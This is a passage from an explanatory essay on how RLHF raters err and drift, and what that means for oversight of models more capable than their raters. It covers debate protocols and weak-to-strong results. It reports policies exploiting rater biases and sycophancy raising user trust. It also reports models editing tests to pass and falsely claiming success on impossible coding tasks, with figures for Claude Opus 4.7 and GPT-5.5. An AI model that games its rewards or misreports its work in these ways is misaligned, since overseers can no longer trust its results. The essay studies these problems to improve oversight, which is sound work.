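Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. One participant reasoned that GPT-4's answer must be right because no information had "specifically disputed" it.

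That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a correct one. A careful rater who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should become 83% confident. But the rater's confidence should drop to zero whenever the research exposes an error, so average confidence in *wrong* answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the study it rose instead, so participants must have given too much weight to finding no contradiction, or counted support for one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

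Recchia and colleagues don't report whether participants improved from the first question to the last. The published instructions include no step where participants learned the correct answer, so the students who got no feedback are probably the closest comparison.

An earlier experiment by the same team was more encouraging. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They answered 71% correctly, while GPT-3.5 scored 75% by itself. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, which didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy but did help when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong. The benefit in those cases comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the idea behind debate.

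### What earlier successes depended on

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the chatbot.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found a different pattern. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were right most often when they sent no messages. In a repeat of the study with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer.

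This strategy can beat both partners without anyone detecting an error through conversation. Let $k$ be the share of questions that the person can answer, and $m$ the chatbot's accuracy on those questions. Working together then improves on the chatbot's accuracy by

$$k(1-m)$$

If the person knows 40% of the answers and the chatbot is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, they score 85% together, 10 points more than the chatbot alone. The whole gain comes from the person correcting the chatbot on questions they could already answer. On the 60% they can't answer, they accept every mistake, and more experience with the chatbot wouldn't change that unless something revealed the mistakes.

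The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so cross-examination might have helped even though it was associated with lower accuracy. The strategy also can't explain the success that Bowman and colleagues found on questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read. On those questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

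### When a rater's standards move

Raters' judgments can also change for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about the model, such as the working conditions that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes. The usual way to test for change is to show raters the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

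That sounds like a large change, but a rater with fixed preferences could produce it. Someone who picks the answer they like less 20% of the time, at random, would agree with their earlier choices in

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

of comparisons. To show drift, the changes have to lean in one direction.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) checked whether two annotators' standards changed over time as they judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One annotator's standard stayed about the same after an initial period. The other labeled 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the increase looks more like a change between days than steadily growing irritation. With so few annotators and labels, it could also be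 chance.

When a person repeats an annotation task, their labels can shift in a pattern not seen in a model's. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert and several language models repeatedly divide Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the text in much the same places but tended to start each role one segment earlier or later than before. The models started the roles in the same places each time. A simulated annotator that only makes random errors would not reproduce the expert's kind of change.

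Researchers have little direct evidence about how preference raters change over weeks. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and timing data needed to measure this.

### Picking up a model's bias

In the worst case, raters adopt the model's errors as their own standard. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

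New participants then did the task with the network. They answered, saw its answer and could change their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. By the last part of 300 trials, they chose it 61.4% of the time before seeing the network's answer. This shift didn't happen with human partners, and people who worked alone tended to lose their initial bias with practice.

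Glickman and Sharot also tested why the network exaggerated the bias, by adding the same three-point bias to two sets of labels. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network reproduced the bias exactly. When they were otherwise random, it chose "more sad" every time, because that was the best available guess. A scripted annotator with a small bias and no noise could therefore understate how much the same bias would grow if it came from inconsistent people. The network was an image classifier, though, and a reward model might behave differently.

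The participants were also judging faces rather than the network's work, but similar effects appear in more familiar settings. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased AI system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers increased users' trust in a model and their dependence on it. If those users also rate the answers, flattery could earn higher ratings over time.

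### What fresh labels change

Whether raters' experience affects the policy depends on when developers collect the labels. If they collect labels only once, the reward model is still trained on the raters' early mistakes, even if every rater later learns to avoid them. A scripted annotator's fixed error is a reasonable assumption for this kind of training.

If developers collect new labels in each round of training, the reward can change as raters' preferences change. In the earlier example, one round of training with $\beta = 0.1$ raised the share of answers with unsupported citations from 5% to 28%, because raters preferred them 55% of the time. The table shows the effect of further rounds if each uses only new labels and penalizes drift from the previous round's policy.

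| How often raters prefer the flaw in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 55%, 55%, 55% | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| Growing suspicion: 55%, 50%, 45% | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| Growing trust: 55%, 60%, 65% | 28% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

The result also depends on how developers apply the KL penalty. If they always measure drift from the original model, the fixed error produces a rate of 28% in every round. Suspicious raters would bring the rate down to 0.7% by the third round, and trusting raters would push it up to 96%. A single run with a scripted annotator can't distinguish these cases, because they all look the same at the end of the first round.

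General distrust, like leniency, cancels out when a rater compares two answers from the same policy. Growing suspicion helps only if it makes the rater check sources or penalize a particular habit. The policy may then switch to a habit that raters haven't learned to recognize.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data repeatedly when a policy starts to produce unusual outputs, and using calibration tasks and regular audits when raters' standards drift. These remedies could conflict, because calibration tasks made before a trick appeared might teach raters to stop penalizing it.

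### Which raters find out that they were wrong?

Programmers who can run a full set of tests are in a similar position to Jones and colleagues' participants who saw the correct answers, as are raters whose employer regularly shows them the answers to test questions. Users sometimes get feedback too, but it may come hours after they clicked the thumbs-up button. For example, they may arrive at a restaurant and find that the chatbot never booked a table.

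Annotators who compare long answers about unfamiliar subjects are closer to the group without feedback. They may also lack a consistent model to learn about. On LMArena, for example, voters compare anonymous models, so they can learn to recognize a common trick but can't easily build up a record for one model before they vote.

Users of a single assistant may find it hardest to learn from experience with medical, financial and career advice. As Jones and colleagues note, the results can take months to appear and have many other causes, so even someone who follows bad advice may never connect it with the outcome.

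Giving raters more feedback wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If the test questions are a random sample of a good model's answers, nearly all will be correct, and raters may learn to trust the model as the students did. To make raters more careful about unsupported citations, the test questions would have to include enough of those citations for raters to get some wrong.

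## Which conclusions hold when the model is more capable than its raters?

Employers can show raters the right answers only if somebody knows them, and as models improve, there will be more questions whose answers nobody knows. Recchia and colleagues argue that people did well in earlier supervision experiments partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models get better. Experiments with scripted annotators always have an answer key, but the annotators make only the errors their designers thought of.

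### A small error that ruins the inference

Any method that learns from human choices has to assume something about how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate that assumption needs to be. They studied programs that infer what a person wants, represented by the parameters $\theta$ of a reward function, from the person's actions. The program picks the $\theta$ that makes those actions most probable under an assumed model of the person. RLHF does much the same with comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula as its assumed model.

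Their first result is discouraging. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. There is a possible person whose behavior is within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the model in every situation, and who would be more likely to take the observed actions than any others. Yet the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ are far from the person's true ones, $\theta^*$:

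$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

The right-hand side is half the largest squared distance between any two possible goals. If $\tilde\theta$ falls in the middle of the range, the constant is at most a quarter. The error doesn't shrink as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a program has an almost correct model of a person but infers nearly the opposite of what they want. The person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the program infers their preference $\theta$, which is near 0 if they like low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. If the person picks 1, the program infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But suppose people who like low numbers are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, they land in it only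 about 0.03% of the time, and their behavior differs from the model by a KL divergence of about 0.006. When one of them does pick 1, the program still infers that they like high numbers.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to sit exactly on the actions in the data.

### When small errors stay small

Their second result assumes that only one $\theta^*$ fits the person's behavior best, and that both the real and the assumed behavior are strongly log-concave in $\theta$. Roughly, this means that each action points to one region of possible goals, and becomes steadily less probable as $\theta$ moves away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. The expected error then satisfies

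$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real behavior, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed behavior, and $c$ measures how strongly log-concave the two are. The average on the right covers the situations $s$ that the person actually encounters. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the squared error in the inferred goal.

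The assumption can fail without any contrived bias. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of goals. The assumption also fails for a modern reward model, a large neural network in which many different settings of the weights produce the same scores. The theorem therefore doesn't cover RLHF directly.

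The experiments support the optimistic result. In simulated grids, the demonstrator was either too confident that its moves would work or too impatient to go for a distant reward. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, it misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to play. As the demonstrator's real behavior moved further from the assumed behavior, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally.

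Ten people also played Lunar Lander, and Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitation into the assumed model of human play, the inferred landing spot became more accurate. But this test treated the players as one average person and improved the assumed model by moving it toward their actual play. It didn't test the effect of the rare quirks that cause trouble in the first theorem.

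Small errors in the model of the person may also be the wrong case to study. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that assumed ordinary noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a shortsighted person may walk toward a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther away, and a program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes by default that raters are noisily rational.

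### Why optimization finds the bad cases

Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred reward, not the performance of a policy trained on it. They explain that no general bound on performance is possible, because some environments amplify even small differences between the inferred and true rewards.

Training a policy can have a similar effect. The bound averages over situations the person encounters, so a mistake about one answer in a million barely affects it. But the policy chooses which answers to give. If the starting model produces a certain kind of flawed answer with probability $p$, a policy that gives only such answers, in the same proportions as before, has a KL divergence from the starting model of

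$$\log\frac{1}{p}$$

A policy that gives only answers with the flaw has a KL divergence from the original policy of 4.6 nats if the flaw originally appears in one answer in a hundred, and 13.8 if it appears in one in a million. Making the flaw ten thousand times rarer therefore only triples the divergence. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would use the more common flaw in half of its answers if the reward model overrated it by 0.46 points, and the rarer one if the reward model overrated it by 1.38.

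Real training is less thorough, because it can reinforce only what the policy tries. A run that samples 100,000 answers would probably never produce the one-in-a-million flaw. Capability may matter mainly because a model that can predict what its raters will like could try such an answer much more often, giving training something to reinforce.

### Errors that a strong model can copy

A capable model might also see past its raters' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a model that knows more than they do. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model recovered:

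$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

A PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was much lower for reward models trained on ChatGPT comparisons, the task closest to RLHF. The best combination of methods recovered 30–40% there, and it used true labels to decide when to stop training.

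In an appendix, Burns and colleagues held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of mistakes it made. The first supervisor used some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it perfectly. The student learned the mistakes too and ended up little better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the copyable ones, the student removed the random ones and kept the others.

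They then tried other patterns of error on the language tasks, such as flipping the labels of the longest questions. The results varied widely between patterns, even when the labels were equally accurate, and students learned the longest-question rule especially fast. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a line to every question stating the weak model's answer, which made the supervisor trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

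We can learn little from a scripted annotator's error rate alone. The Mistake teacher in *B-Pref* is close to the easiest case for a strong student because its errors are random, while the citation script is close to the hardest because a student can learn its rule from a few examples.

Human mistakes are probably moderately easy for models to copy today, but they could become easier. Burns and colleagues found that their largest students copied weak models' mistakes less than smaller ones did. They warn that this may not hold for human mistakes, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A model trained on large amounts of human writing has been trained far more to imitate people than to imitate GPT-2. If human mistakes are easier to copy, their main experiments are too optimistic about human supervision. They also tested only how well students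 learned from labels, and left it to later work to test whether the resulting reward models would withstand optimization.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes a simple class of students that learn linearly from their labels. The student's squared error is the error it would make with perfect labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A student that can represent more makes fewer errors of its own but inherits more of its supervisor's, and in the limit it reproduces the supervisor exactly. Pretrained language models aren't linear students, and Burns and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge from pretraining can move these models toward the right answer.

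One way to limit the damage is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which of a weak model's labels are correct from the model's internal activity. We can't read a human rater's internal activity in this way, so the method wouldn't work with human raters even if it succeeded with a simulated one.

### Telling the model how its raters are biased

Another remedy is to keep the biased labels and describe the bias to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they tell the model that an ideal evaluator will judge its answers, and hope that it gives the answers such an evaluator would prefer.

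In one of their two experiments, Harris and colleagues trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward simulated an evaluator who likes agreement. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The model was also given a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested it with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

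The model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards, the figure was 47.6%, so the descriptions had to be accurate for the method to work. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

The rewards made this test easier than it looks. Whenever $s$ was below 1, honesty already earned more than agreement, so the model had many examples of evaluators who rewarded the truth and only had to extend the pattern. Without a description, the model had little reason to prefer honesty. If $s$ was evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it.

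The other experiment had no unbiased examples. Harris and colleagues trained a model with descriptions on political writing from four positions, two progressive and two conservative, and then asked it for unbiased answers. An AI grader judged 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without descriptions. But the original model scored 82.0% before training on the slanted writing, so the descriptions prevented just under half of the drop.

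Both experiments used planted biases that the researchers could describe exactly. A developer could tell a model that some raters rarely open cited papers, but couldn't describe a weakness that nobody had noticed. It is also unclear how well the method works when a description is only partly right.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

A paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discusses those unnoticed weaknesses. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do the research that would show whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of that work has no clear test of success, and people's judgment of it is systematically flawed. They argue that training the agents on human approval would leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents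 aren't trying to deceive anyone.

This can happen even while training makes the model better. Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake, each in 10% of its answers. Raters catch 90% of the obvious kind and 10% of the subtle kind, and training reduces each kind in proportion to how often raters catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an obvious mistake | 10% | 1% |
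| Answers with a subtle mistake | 10% | 9% |
| All answers with a mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Answers where reviewers catch a mistake | 10% | 1.8% |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers miss | 50% | 82% |

The model makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers notice fewer than a fifth as many as before, so they could easily think it has improved much more than it has. If some subtle mistakes also make answers more appealing, training would increase them, as in the citation example. Both effects may have occurred with Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

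Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. An agent might put a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. Human researchers rarely do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Other results may depend on arguments that no person can follow. And agents built from the same model may make the same errors, so ten studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

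These are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how large the effects are. They note that many of the mistakes current models make on complex research are still relatively easy to catch. But their argument matters here because a scripted annotator leaves out the difficulty of finding the mistakes that raters miss. The script's designer decides in advance which mistakes will go unnoticed, and so knows where to look for them afterward. A developer working with human raters would have to find those mistakes using reviewers who, by definition, tend to miss them.

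### Assuming that people are rarely wrong

If nobody can list people's mistakes, it might be enough to assume they are rare. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for AISI, Irving (2025) proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without assuming which ones.

Irving builds this into a debate. One AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total and replace people's answers to them with any answers he likes. Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes, so a winning argument can't depend on any small set of mistaken human judgments.

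A list of Bob's choices would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob that outputs, for any question, whether to reject the human answer. Sampling questions would show whether the copy rejects too many answers. But it would have to compute much of its strategy in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

A second problem is that people's error rate depends on which questions they get. They may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. If people's normal error rate is $\varepsilon$ and a debate makes no question more than $K$ times as common as usual, their error rate in the debate is at most $K\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, making some questions fifty times as common could leave people wrong half the time. Developers can record which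 questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that $\varepsilon$ can't be measured for many of the questions that matter, because nobody has the right answers to compare with people's answers. Dai also worried that Bob could reject exactly the few answers relevant to the claim under debate, so Alice would lose even when she was right.

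Irving offered two partial solutions. Developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a larger, more expert team more time, then use those answers to estimate how often ordinary raters are wrong. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The first only works where extra effort brings people closer to the truth, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake that the experts share. The second finds the most cautious setting at which the system still makes progress on useful work, but that setting may not be cautious enough.

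Li and Cai prove a similar limit for their linear students. They construct two situations in which the unlabeled data and the supervisors' answers are identical, but learning from the first supervisor helps in one and hurts in the other. More unlabeled data could not distinguish the two situations. A limited number of correct labels could, but even a few might be unavailable for questions beyond human ability.

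Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wanted a much richer theory of human error that covers fatigue, time pressure and manipulation. A single fraction captures none of these, although it does allow for errors that aren't random.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Other theoretical work also relies on conclusions that don't depend on a few judgments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes debate rules in which Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, and Bob can win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do but in fact at most 49 do, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that exactly 50 do, Bob can win by objecting that a single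 error would overturn her conclusion.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that a single AI can be enough if changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. Suppose an AI claims that people would approve a long contract if they reviewed every passage, and that changing 1% of their answers wouldn't alter the verdict. If the claim is false, the AI must have misreported more than 1% of the answers, and checking 300 at random would expose it about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind works for every task, because some results depend on every answer being right.

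These guarantees are mostly about AI systems that misreport or misuse human judgment. They use people's answers as the standard, so they protect against wrong answers only when those are too few to change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people, but neither would correct a mistake that most people share.

### Do scripts overstate the danger or understate it?

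Scripted annotators arguably make exploitation look worse than it is. A planted flaw is usually strong, consistent and simple, which makes it easier to find and copy. The human preference for citations in *Search Arena* was about a tenth as strong as the two-point bonus in the citation example, and some of the researchers who voted on *SciArena* would have penalized the same habit. A more capable model can also get high ratings more often by answering correctly, so it has less to gain from exploiting a flaw.

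The opposite argument is that human raters have many flaws, while a scripted annotator has only one. Suppose a policy could adopt any of $N$ unhelpful habits, and raters' bias toward or against each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 points. To exploit the raters, the policy only has to adopt the habit they overrate most.

| Habits the policy can try | Expected bonus for the best one |
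|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 |

A policy that can try a million habits would find one worth more than the citation script's two points, even though raters have no bias on average and only a mild one toward most habits. These numbers are only an illustration. Real habits overlap, and some would make an answer so much worse in other ways that raters would reject it. But the calculation shows how both arguments can be right, because a script can exaggerate the damage from the flaw it contains and still underestimate the damage from all the flaws a capable model could find.

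The second argument seems more important for models more capable than their raters. The first depends on human weaknesses being mild and hard to exploit, but a more capable policy can exploit them more easily because it searches more widely and predicts raters better. This is a judgment about only the direction of the error. Experiments with scripted annotators can't show how many weaknesses people have or how quickly a model would find them.

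Experiments with people could come closer to the case where a model is more capable than its raters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise tasks that only experts can judge reliably, with the experts supplying the answer key. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest checking their results by having third graders supervise the strongest models. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, proposes studying whether it helps to give confident raters more weight, let raters confer or allow them more time, and whether small changes in people's answers would upset the result of a debate. In all of these experiments, somebody still knows more than the raters, so they could reveal weaknesses that experts can recognize but not ones that experts share.

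### Tasks that a machine can check

Some tasks avoid the problem because their reward doesn't depend on what a rater notices. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, however persuasive or confusing the proof is to a person. A model can therefore become far better than people at proving theorems without learning to exploit their judgment. The scripted annotator here is the proof checker itself rather than a substitute for a human rater, so results obtained with it apply directly to the system that developers use.

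People can still make mistakes when they set up the task. Someone has to judge whether a formal statement expresses what they meant, and tests for a computer program may cover only the easy cases, as in Wen and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues note that when a coding environment is even slightly misconfigured, models often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

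Cheating of this kind can also spread to work that people judge. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then acted dishonestly in situations unrelated to code.
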